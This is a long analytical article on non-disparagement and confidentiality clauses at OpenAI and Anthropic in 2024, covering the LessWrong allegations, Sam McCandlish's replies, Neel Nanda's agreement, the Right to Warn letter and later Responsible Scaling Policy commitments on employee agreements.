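# Anthropic's 2024 admission that it used non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements

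## Non-disparagement clauses and the OpenAI affair of May 2024

In July 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, acknowledged that its standard severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, in which departing employees promised not to criticize the company. Co-founder Sam McCandlish made the admission on the forum LessWrong, replying to an allegation by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, that Anthropic had also forbidden signers to mention the promise. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed was free to say so.

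Such contracts were in the news because of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the news site Vox, that OpenAI made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned.

### What a departing employee signs

A severance agreement is a contract that a company offers to a departing employee, usually one it has dismissed or laid off. The company pays money it does not otherwise owe, often a few weeks' or months' salary, and the employee makes promises in return. The main promise is normally not to sue. Even a company that expects to win a wrongful-dismissal case will pay to avoid it, because defending it is expensive and requires explaining in court why the company dismissed the employee.

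A person who signs a non-disparagement clause promises not to say negative things about the company, and often about its directors and business. Defamation law already gives a company some remedy against damaging falsehoods, so the clause mostly adds protection against criticism that is true or a matter of opinion. Employers can argue that they need the clause because a former employee can tell one side of a messy dismissal in public, while the company can rarely answer without exposing personnel matters and inviting a lawsuit.

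A confidentiality clause, unlike a non-disparagement clause, forbids the signer to disclose certain information, whether or not the disclosure reflects badly on anyone. Its least controversial use is to protect trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI employee William Saunders defines these as information about how internal AI and software systems work that another organization could use to replicate them. He distinguishes trade secrets from the much larger class of confidential information, which includes anything nonpublic, even internal discussions and safety systems that give no competitive advantage.

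A former employee who publishes the design of an unreleased model while praising it breaks a confidentiality clause but not a non-disparagement clause. If the same person reads only the company's public blog posts and says its safety plans are inadequate, that breaks only the non-disparagement clause. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, discussed how the two clauses interact in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post about former OpenAI staff. Barnes wrote that confidentiality agreements already rule out criticism based on what someone saw inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. On that view, even if a company dropped all its non-disparagement clauses, its best-informed critics could still say little.

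The two kinds of clause can also work together. Many severance agreements have a confidentiality clause that covers the agreement itself, usually so that colleagues do not learn what someone received and ask for the same. OpenAI's version had the employee promise to keep "the terms and monetary settlement amount of this Agreement completely confidential", forever. A promise not to disparage is one of the terms. The signer therefore may not criticise the company and may not explain why, an arrangement best called a concealed non-disparagement agreement. Someone who hears a former employee say nothing bad about the company has no way of knowing that a contract accounts for it. (Much of the writing on the affair uses "NDA" loosely for the whole package, which blurs the difference between promising to keep secrets and promising not to criticise.)

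### OpenAI's exit agreement

Piper's first report appeared at the end of a confusing week. On Monday 13 May, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Then Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, resigned, as did Jan Leike, who had led with him the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In his first public statement, Leike said only "I resigned". Outsiders speculated about what had gone wrong, while former employees, who might have known, were not talking.

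Piper had seen an agreement in which OpenAI barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Employees who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity.

That last threat set the agreement apart. Equity is a share in the ownership of a company, and it vests when the employee has worked long enough to earn it under the contract. At a private company such as OpenAI, then valued at about $80 billion, it often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. Someone who refuses to sign an ordinary severance agreement gives up a bonus, but an OpenAI employee who refused stood to lose past pay, likely worth millions of dollars. Contract law calls what each side gives the other "consideration", and as Piper later reported, the only consideration OpenAI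 gave for the signature was letting employees keep equity they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, was the first to show publicly what refusing to sign the non-disparagement agreement could cost. According to AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in AI, his refusal put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk.

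OpenAI first replied after the story ran, saying that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. Asked whether the policy had changed, OpenAI's spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation", repeated that the company had never used it, and claimed he had not known about it.

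Piper's second report for Vox, listed by AllSides as *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), made that last claim harder to accept when it was published on 22 May. One leaked termination letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, told employees with vested equity that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity, which contained several passages giving the company wide power to take equity back or stop people selling it. A signature does not prove that the signer read every clause, and OpenAI did not answer Piper's question about the contradiction. But Kwon had told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month before, so some people at OpenAI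 knew of the problem before any journalist wrote about it.

The documents also showed how OpenAI got departing employees to sign. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was just doing things by the book. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer consulted by Piper, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

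After one former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling this person that it could cancel their equity. It warned instead that they could be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company lets current and former staff sell their shares. Shares are worth little to a holder who cannot sell them, and OpenAI could make this threat while truthfully stating that it had never clawed back any equity. A spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

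It is doubtful that a court would have enforced the agreement. IT Brew (2024) noted that the US National Labor Relations Board had severely restricted non-disparagement provisions in severance agreements the year before, though its decision did not protect supervisors. Barnes, who had signed, assumed at the time that the agreement could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and reported getting legal advice afterwards that the whole agreement was unlikely to hold up. But OpenAI could exclude someone from a tender offer without going to court. A former employee who tested the contract would also have risked a lawsuit under a clause that made signers liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

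### The retreat, and who it left out

OpenAI gave way within a week. In a statement to Vox on 22 May, it said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and releasing former employees from existing obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It wrote to former staff the next day. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the message assured them that OpenAI had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg said the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

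The wording of the emails varied in ways that matter legally. Former employees compared them in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. One quoted a sentence saying OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". A non-enforcement promise like this leaves the obligation in the contract, so the signer has to rely on the company not to change its mind. Another had received an email "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision", which ends the obligation, but only for the provisions it names.

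OpenAI wrote in an email that it would release Barnes from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions of the main agreement, but said only that it did not intend to enforce similar provisions in other documents. Barnes was unsure how much legal force the email had, because under the original agreement any change required a written document signed by both parties.

One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 was released from the non-disparagement promise and wanted to say so publicly, but then noticed that the promise not to acknowledge the agreement was still in force. Read strictly, that promise prohibited even the sentence "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement". The former employee wrote to the human resources department for permission and got it, but others may have stayed quiet. A company that wants its former staff to speak has to lift both obligations and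 tell them that it has.

The canaries post counted more than 500 people who might have signed, of whom five had publicly reported their release. Piper, commenting there, was still "quite confident" that OpenAI had widely retracted the contract. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to Piper before the change later confirmed their release, and many others did so afterwards. Except for people with mutual agreements, Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received an email releasing them. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get one, but could be released if they asked. Piper's evidence seems better than the public count, since people might have many reasons not to announce their release.

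Mutual agreements remained in force. In a mutual agreement, the company and the departing person each promise not to disparage the other, which usually means the person had enough standing to bargain for something in return. OpenAI did not publish a list of who had one. Piper named Sutskever and thought Anthropic's leadership was "likely" also included, since Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been under a standard agreement until the release, also guessed that mutual agreements covered the people who originally left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. If they were right, the agreements still bound some of the people whose opinion of OpenAI the public would most want to hear.

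### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, among them Kokotajlo, Hilton and Saunders. The other two had worked at Google DeepMind, and one of them, Neel Nanda, had earlier worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, four of them still at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

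The signers argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account. They considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them involved none. They asked companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company "will not enter into or enforce any agreement that prohibits 'disparagement'" or criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate against such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.

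The demand covered only criticism related to risk, so a company could accept it and still use non-disparagement clauses to stop former employees from criticizing, say, an unpleasant manager. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future. The signers asked for less on confidentiality. They accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, and wanted employees to raise confidential concerns first through an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organization, once an adequate channel existed. They claimed a freedom to go public only where such a process was missing or had failed.

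Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted on the day the letter came out that it gave few details about what the signers had seen. This may be partly because, as the signers complained, broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns.

### Why attention turned to other companies

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted a few days before the letter, covered where OpenAI's former staff had gone. The title refers to warrant canaries. When the US National Security Agency makes a telecommunications provider hand over customer data, it typically also forbids the provider to disclose this. In response, some companies posted a notice that they had never received such an order, which they could take down if one arrived. The post similarly invited former OpenAI employees who were free of the obligations to say so. Each person who did would make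 the silence of the rest more conspicuous.

The post came with an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff, many of whom now worked on AI policy or safety evaluations. Among those it singled out were Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The post did not establish that any of them had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Several other people wrote in to say they had never signed one, and were removed from the list. The post argued that the public could not trust someone to evaluate or regulate a company while that person might be under a secret obligation not to criticise it.

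Hilton thought this overstated, because people in such posts usually have other good reasons to avoid attacking particular companies, few of them need to disparage companies as part of their job, and OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had sued. Hilton also thought the post misread the contract as banning anything that might lower the company's value, and a note added to the post on 1 June conceded that this might be right. Another commenter wanted positive evidence before anyone alleged a breach of trust, such as a bland public statement from a person who later turned out to have known something bad. The reply was that outsiders could hardly ever obtain such evidence, because an employee bound by the contract and an employee with no complaints behave the same way. Hilton's argument about what individuals probably did is stronger, but the reply is still right about what outsiders could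 know, and disclosing the agreements would have solved that problem with almost no downside.

The discussion soon turned to Anthropic, when one participant asked whether Dario and Daniela Amodei, Clark, McCandlish and others who had left OpenAI to build the company should be presumed to still be under mutual agreements with OpenAI. The question was about what Anthropic's leaders could say about OpenAI, but the same reasoning applied to what Anthropic's former employees could say about Anthropic. OpenAI had been using its agreements since at least 2017, and they had stayed secret for years because the people who knew about them had promised not to mention them. The lack of complaints from former employees of other AI companies was therefore no evidence that those companies did not do the same.

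## What was alleged and what Anthropic admitted

Around the start of July 2024, Habryka posted a short note on LessWrong alleging that Anthropic, much like OpenAI, had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he was confident of this "on the basis of private information I can't share". The company, he wrote, had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it, or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about the promise.

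Habryka noted one important difference from OpenAI, in that he did not know of Anthropic withholding vested equity or doing anything like it. He still thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad. The suspicion was not new, since someone had already opened a prediction market on the question, but Habryka claimed to know that it was true.

### What Habryka would not say

Some readers thought the first version of the note referred to every employee. This confused a full-time Anthropic employee, who had reread their own contract a few days earlier and was fairly sure it had no such clause. The employee asked whether Habryka meant "at least one employee". He said yes, apologized for the ambiguity, and added "at least some" to the text, so the allegation did not specify how often Anthropic had used such agreements.

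Habryka disclosed very little else. When asked for his best guess at the number of cases, he declined because the answer might reveal too much about confidential matters. He explained that he was deliberately using "employee" to mean both current and former staff, to protect his sources. Readers had no document or named witness, so at this stage whether they believed the claim depended on how much they trusted Habryka. Other users could vote to agree with the note, but one commenter pointed out that it was hard to tell whether those voters had evidence or just shared Habryka's disapproval.

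Another commenter, who opposed Anthropic's work, worried about how Habryka might have learned this. If a source had signed a secrecy agreement and then broken it anonymously, people would be less able to trust each other's promises, and the commenter wanted to preserve that trust even in this case. Habryka would neither confirm nor deny that his source had been under contract. Someone with no inside knowledge later replied that a breach would matter less if the source had correctly expected Anthropic to give up the secrecy once it found out. That defence is fairly weak, since a source could hardly have been sure of this beforehand. But the objection also assumes a breach that nobody has shown. Habryka claimed that Anthropic had asked people to sign, and someone who read the offer and turned it down might have promised nothing.

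### Staff who had signed nothing

One participant asked whether anyone from Anthropic would explicitly deny being under such an agreement. A current employee did, adding that Anthropic had never offered one and that they would refuse any non-disparagement agreement that barred them from disclosing it. A former employee who had left in June 2023 was not under one either. Someone pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo was also not under OpenAI's agreement, but only because he had refused it. The former employee then clarified that Anthropic had not offered any such paperwork or any incentive to sign it.

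The former employee's denial is more useful than those of current staff because it shows that Anthropic did not ask everyone who left to make a non-disparagement promise. Current employees could report only what they had seen so far, and their employment contracts might tell them nothing about a document first given to them on their last day. OpenAI put its non-disparagement promise in its exit papers, and according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, many people still working there did not realize that former colleagues were under any such restriction.

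### McCandlish's reply

McCandlish answered within days in a comment, writing as "we" for the company. LessWrong lists this comment and a later, shorter one in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. Readers had some reason to doubt it because the account was new and unverified, but one of them noted that Jack Clark, another co-founder, had confirmed on Twitter that the comment was Anthropic's official position. (Clark posted on 4 July 2024, according to the timestamp encoded in his post's ID.) Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the comment in full in his newsletter, *AI #72*, and described Anthropic's practice as less bad than OpenAI's but similar in key ways.

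McCandlish first said that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, and that employees had never risked losing their equity by criticizing the company. Nobody in the discussion contradicted this, and it fits what Habryka had written.

McCandlish's main admission was that Anthropic's severance agreements had in the past contained non-disparagement terms "by default", as had some of its employment contracts outside the United States. This was broader than Habryka's allegation of at least one case. A person who accepted severance would normally have accepted the clause too, unless they negotiated it away. The admission also addresses part of the allegation about money, since companies pay people to sign severance agreements, though McCandlish gave no amounts.

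McCandlish called these "narrow cases". Habryka objected that a default in all severance agreements sounded like the opposite of narrow. Another commenter replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they fire or lay off, and cited the employee who left in June 2023 as evidence that Anthropic had not asked everyone. Habryka accepted that this would make the statement substantially more accurate. He asked McCandlish whether people who resigned had also received severance agreements, and if so under what conditions. McCandlish did not answer this in either of his two comments, so it remains unclear what share of departing staff Anthropic asked to sign.

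McCandlish's reference to non-US employment contracts deserved more attention than it got. People normally sign these contracts when they join a company, and Habryka remarked that asking for non-disparagement then would have been very weird and that not even OpenAI had done so. Yet McCandlish seems to have admitted that Anthropic did this with some staff outside the United States. If so, Anthropic had bound some people while they still worked there, and an employee whose own contract had no such clause could not assume the same was true for colleagues in other countries.

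McCandlish also said that Anthropic had recognized that its routine use of the clauses conflicted with its mission, and that it had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. That would mean the company started about a week after OpenAI's retreat and a month before Habryka's note, without announcing it. A later critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of...*, claims that Anthropic changed its practice only when it became public. Neither McCandlish nor the critique gives evidence for or against the 1 June date. McCandlish did not say when the removals would be finished.

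McCandlish said that people who had already signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreement against anyone who raised concerns about safety at the company. He did not fully release them from the agreement.

The rest of the comment was about Anthropic's intentions, except for a note that employees could anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. An Anthropic employee said in the thread that an internal policy document linked to an outside reporting platform, which people could also use after leaving. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was McCandlish, or to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled them. A commenter said they would want concerns about the chief executive to go to a board member other than Daniela or Dario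 Amodei, and the employee agreed to suggest it. The reporting line may well be useful, but it doesn't address Habryka's allegation, which was about what staff could say to people outside the company.

A LessWrong user called aysja noticed that McCandlish's comment did not really address the secrecy. Habryka had complained about non-disparagement agreements that people could not mention, and McCandlish had not said whether Anthropic's severance agreements were among them. McCandlish came closest to answering in a bracketed remark, "we regret that some previous agreements were unclear on this point", which referred to whether signers could disclose that they had signed.

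### The dispute over "unclear"

Habryka replied that this seemed, as far as he could tell, "a straightforward lie". He was very confident that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign an agreement that very clearly prohibited mentioning the non-disparagement clause, and he had found no ambiguity in the agreements he had seen. His original note had not mentioned that he had seen any agreements himself. He asked McCandlish to clarify the remark.

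The best evidence on this point comes from Nanda, who worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, his page of short posts on LessWrong, he confirmed that his separation agreement contained a concealed non-disparagement clause. In the discussion with McCandlish, he wrote that the agreement was "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms, and that he did not see how he could be misinterpreting it. By then Anthropic had released him at his request.

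When someone asked for the wording, Nanda published most of both clauses. In the non-disparagement clause, each party promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark about the other party" or its directors, officers or employees. Because of the word "or", even a true remark could break the promise if it was disparaging. The clause made exceptions for reporting crimes to the police and breaches of regulation to regulators, and for disclosures protected by the whistleblowing provisions of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996. In the confidentiality clause, both parties agreed to keep secret "the terms and existence of this agreement" and the circumstances that led to Nanda's departure. He had negotiated two limited exceptions, which he preferred not to publish but did not think changed anything.

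Nanda's account of signing is fairly favorable to Anthropic. He received a cash payment, and the company did not threaten to take away anything he had already earned. He had no equity, so his case only weakly supports McCandlish's claim that Anthropic never put equity at risk. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement and negotiated some changes. Anthropic had recommended this lawyer but was willing to pay for one Nanda chose. He did not push back on the concealed clause. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered declining to sign.

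Nanda was still bound by this agreement when he signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June, since he asked Anthropic to release him only after the discussion of Habryka's note had begun. The letter opposed non-disparagement agreements. The press had covered OpenAI's for weeks, so readers could have guessed that the signers from OpenAI had personal experience of them. Readers could not have known that Nanda did too, and he was not allowed to tell them.

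Nanda's agreement shows that "unclear" was the wrong word for at least one contract. Whether McCandlish lied is harder to settle. His remark covered only "some" agreements, and Anthropic may have had others that were unclear. For instance, if an agreement made only its "terms" confidential, a signer might reasonably wonder whether they could disclose that it contained a non-disparagement promise. Nanda's agreement also made its own existence confidential, so it left no such doubt. But regretting a lack of clarity implies that signers had been free to speak all along and might not have realized it. Nanda had not been free to speak, so the remark would have misled a reader who knew nothing else.

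One commenter thought the phrase "unclear on this point" was acceptable, arguing that everyone understands what a spokesperson means by it and that Habryka had already won. Another participant was sure that McCandlish had meant to suggest the agreements were merely unclear, and offered to bet on how a randomly chosen reader would interpret the phrase. I expect that participant would win, since few people who read that an agreement was unclear would conclude that it explicitly banned signers from mentioning it.

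Nanda's more charitable explanation was that McCandlish might not have known the agreement existed. That is plausible, since a co-founder might not have read the exit papers of someone who left two years earlier. It would clear McCandlish of lying, but it excuses Anthropic less, because the company had written the agreement and another co-founder had confirmed McCandlish's comment as its official position.

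McCandlish made a partial concession in a second comment, writing, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." The company's position was that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one, "regardless of whether there was a non-disclosure previously preventing it". The word "now" makes this a new permission, whereas the first comment could be read as describing what the agreements had always allowed. McCandlish added that Anthropic would continue to honor its own non-disparagement and confidentiality obligations, for example under mutual agreements, and told anyone with concerns to email the human resources department.

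Habryka replied that this did not answer his question. He wanted Anthropic to confirm on the record that it had asked at least some employees to sign confidential non-disparagement agreements. McCandlish's collected comments contain no further reply.

### Admission, non-denial and testimony

Anthropic admitted that it had used non-disparagement clauses, that they were the default in its severance agreements, and that this conflicted with its mission. It did not explicitly admit that it had forbidden people to mention the clauses, but it did not deny it either. The evidence that it did so comes from Nanda, and it is strong because he quoted the contract, gave his name, and had little reason to invent a grievance against a company he still broadly admired and would consider rejoining.

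The evidence that Anthropic offered concealed agreements to anyone besides Nanda is weaker. Nanda had no clear evidence of other cases, but did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind. Habryka's wording gives this some support, because he described a promise not to say anything that might hurt Anthropic's business, and the clause Nanda published is not that broad. If Nanda was right, Anthropic offered concealed agreements to at least two people. The Effective Altruism Forum critique reports that an employee once tried to push back on the non-disparagement agreement and that Anthropic refused. This cannot have been Nanda, who did not push back, but the critique does not identify the employee or give a source.

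## What former employees were released from

McCandlish said that former employees who had signed non-disparagement agreements were free to disclose that fact, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against those who raised concerns about safety at the company. He did not release them from the agreements altogether. He also announced that Anthropic would drop the clause from future contracts, but this did not change the agreements people had already signed.

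### What the July 2024 statement left in place

Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce old agreements on everything apart from safety. He also asked why a company that thought it wrong to ask future employees for non-disparagement agreements would not want to release past employees from theirs. One possible reason is that a company that dismissed someone after a quarrel with a colleague may want to spare that colleague a public argument. McCandlish did not give this or any other reason, and he answered neither question in his second comment.

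Nanda reported that Anthropic had released him from his "entire concealed non-disparagement", rather than only making an exception for safety. He said its position on other employees remained unclear, but he took his release as a good sign.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic ever gave all its former employees the same release. It may have released others who asked, since McCandlish invited signers with concerns to email the human resources department, and they would have had no need to announce it. But a release on request is less useful than one sent unprompted, as OpenAI did for most of its former staff, because signers have to know it is available and tell a former employer that they want to be free to criticize it. McCandlish did not say that Anthropic would write to signers, so some may not have heard that they could now mention their agreements.

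The permission to disclose was also narrower than it looks. Signers could say that they had signed, but McCandlish did not mention the payment, the exact wording or anything else that a confidentiality clause might cover. Nanda's confidentiality clause covered the circumstances that led to his departure. Suppose Anthropic had dismissed someone for complaining about a safety test, and that person had signed the same clause. After July 2024 they could call the test inadequate without fear of enforcement. Saying "they dismissed me for complaining about it" would have been riskier, because McCandlish's promise concerned only the non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic might well have chosen not to enforce the confidentiality clause, but the signer had no assurance of that.

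McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would continue to honor "all of Anthropic's" obligations of non-disparagement and confidentiality, for example those from mutual agreements. This most naturally means that Anthropic would keep its own promises not to disparage former employees, even while letting them criticize it on safety. The remark could be mistaken for an exception like OpenAI's, which left people with mutual agreements out of its release, so both sides stayed bound. But McCandlish did not say that people with mutual agreements lost the safety exception, and in the same comment he told "everyone" that they could disclose having signed. Anthropic also released Nanda, whose clause bound both parties. Still, someone with a mutual agreement would have been wise to ask for written confirmation.

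### Why a release is worth more than a promise

If a company sues a former employee it has released, the employee can produce the release, which should normally end the case. A former employee with only a non-enforcement promise is in a weaker position, because the contract still forbids the criticism and they have to persuade a court to hold the company to its later promise.

Holding Anthropic to McCandlish's promise could be difficult, because contract law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and the signers gave nothing for this one. British and American courts can still apply a doctrine called promissory estoppel, under which a person who reasonably relied on a promise can stop the other side from going back on it if that would be unjust. A former employee who read McCandlish's comment and then published an attack on Anthropic's safety testing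 would have a good argument for estoppel. But unlike someone with a full release, the former employee would have to show that the attack was about safety, and would face the risk that the company might be able to withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice.

A release should be in writing, and some contracts require both parties to sign any change, which is why Barnes doubted the legal force of OpenAI's email. A web forum comment from a new account falls well short of that standard, even if another co-founder confirmed it.

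Anthropic would have looked terrible if it had sued a safety critic after publicly promising not to, so the promise was probably reliable for criticism that was plainly about safety. It was much less reassuring to people whose complaints were partly about safety and partly about something else, such as a manager's honesty, and they are the most likely to keep quiet.

Technology companies sometimes enforce these clauses. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, describes the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director. According to a British member of parliament, she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order Meta had obtained to stop her disparaging the company. In its defense, Meta said she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

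### The commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy

About three months after McCandlish's comment, Anthropic made a more formal commitment in version 2.0 of its RSP (Anthropic, 2024), which took effect on 15 October. The commitment is a short item headed "Employee agreements". The only earlier numbered version, from September 2023, is very unlikely to have included it because, by McCandlish's account, Anthropic's standard severance agreements still had non-disparagement terms then.

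In the item, Anthropic promises not to bind current staff, former staff or job candidates to any non-disparagement agreement that "could impede or discourage them" from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It adds that if it does offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not stop the signer from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

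The same words appear in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, and in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. Between those versions, Anthropic rewrote the whole document, and in version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. To its credit, Anthropic kept the item on employee agreements unchanged, although a promise about severance paperwork is far less of a burden on an AI company than one that might require it to stop training models.

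The commitment is better than the July statement in some respects. It covers job candidates and rules out new concealed agreements, whereas McCandlish had only lifted the secrecy for people who had already signed. The word "discourage" could also matter a good deal, because Anthropic would be breaking its own policy if it drafted a safety exception so vague that someone might stay silent, unsure whether their criticism qualified.

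In another respect, the RSP is weaker than McCandlish's statement, which described Anthropic as removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements altogether. The RSP allows Anthropic to keep using them on subjects other than safety. Anthropic could pay a departing employee never to criticize its management, compensation or treatment of customers, and still comply. The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic could remove the clause from its templates and still negotiate one in particular cases. But someone reading only the RSP could not tell whether the templates still contained it.

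Anthropic also does not define "safety concern" in the item. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Since the RSP is about catastrophic risks, an officer could argue that complaints about, for example, a chatbot's effect on teenagers fall outside it. The ordinary meaning of "safety" is wider, and it would be odd for Anthropic to adopt the narrow reading in public. A broad definition like the one Saunders gave for the Right to Warn letter would have removed the ambiguity.

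The item also does not change ordinary confidentiality clauses. If Barnes is right that these already prevent most criticism based on inside knowledge, former employees who are free to disparage Anthropic on safety may still be unable to give evidence for their criticism.

The RSP is a voluntary policy, not a contract with staff, so a former employee could cite it in a dispute but probably could not sue Anthropic for breaking it. It does not cancel old agreements, though enforcing one against a safety critic would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise not to "impose" such obligations on former employees. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company. Anthropic could still drop the commitment, but it has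 undertaken to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed.

### Four things a former employee might say

Suppose someone who signed an agreement like Nanda's wants to say publicly, without revealing confidential information, that a safety test was rushed, that managers were incompetent, and that the company's lobbying was harmful. They also want to disclose that the agreement contains a non-disparagement clause. The last column of the table covers a new agreement that Anthropic might offer under the RSP, since the policy does not change existing agreements.

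| Statement | Original agreement | July 2024 statement | Full release | New agreement under the RSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety test was rushed | Forbidden, even if true | Still a breach, but Anthropic promised not to enforce | Allowed | Anthropic may not forbid it |
| Managers were incompetent | Forbidden | Still forbidden, unless the point is about safety | Allowed | Anthropic may forbid it, unless the point is about safety |
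| The company's lobbying was harmful | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear, but a stronger case for protection |
| The agreement has a non-disparagement clause | Forbidden by the confidentiality clause | Allowed | Allowed, if the release covers confidentiality too | Anthropic may not forbid it |

The lobbying case depends on a small difference in wording. McCandlish's promise was about "concerns about safety at Anthropic", which most naturally means how the company builds and tests its models. The RSP item protects "safety concerns about Anthropic". A belief that Anthropic lobbied to weaken a safety law fits the RSP's wording, but it fits McCandlish's less clearly. Neither text would cover a concern about lobbying on taxes.

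Many real safety complaints are partly about managers, such as one who did not understand a test, ignored a warning, or cared more about the launch date. If a release covered only safety concerns, a former employee could present such a complaint as a safety concern, but would have to leave out whatever did not fit and might consult a lawyer before every interview. With a full release, they could say what they thought.

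The first row depends heavily on the assumption about confidential information. A former employee who knows that a test was rushed usually knows it from being there, and if the schedule was never public, a confidentiality clause might forbid them to describe it. Even the full release in the table would leave that clause in place, because it ends only the promise not to disparage.

### How outside raters described it

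In its 2025 entry on Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute credits the company with a "public renouncement of the use of non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements", dated July 2024. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July of that year, repeats the description. This is too generous, because McCandlish renounced the "routine use" of the clauses. He left the old ones in force on matters other than safety, and within months Anthropic had written a policy that provides for new ones. The index entry also omits that the clauses had been the default and that at least one signer could not mention his.

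The institute has some basis for a favorable view. In its notes on best practice, it asks for a public commitment not to enforce old agreements on safety topics, and McCandlish made that commitment.

The 2026 index also rates the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy out of ten, based on 29 items drawn mostly from international standards. Anthropic's average of 5.7 was the highest of the nine companies, just ahead of Google's 5.6 and OpenAI's 5.4. Anthropic scored 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0 on whether their policies state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing.

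Anthropic scored 0 on protection for people who go to the media after internal and regulatory channels have failed, or when the public is in imminent danger. Google scored 10 and OpenAI scored 5. The Future of Life Institute gives 0 wherever it has no information, so the score does not show that Anthropic would punish such a person. It is also consistent with the 9, because a company can refrain from using contracts to silence critics without promising to protect an employee who talks to a journalist. Current employees need that promise more than they need freedom from such contracts, because they could lose their jobs.

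### Reporting inside the company

In July 2024, McCandlish suggested that employees could use Anthropic's anonymous reporting line for "issues like this". A severance clause probably did not count as a breach of the RSP at that time. Since October 2024 such a clause can, because an agreement that stopped someone from raising safety concerns would break the RSP's commitment on employee agreements.

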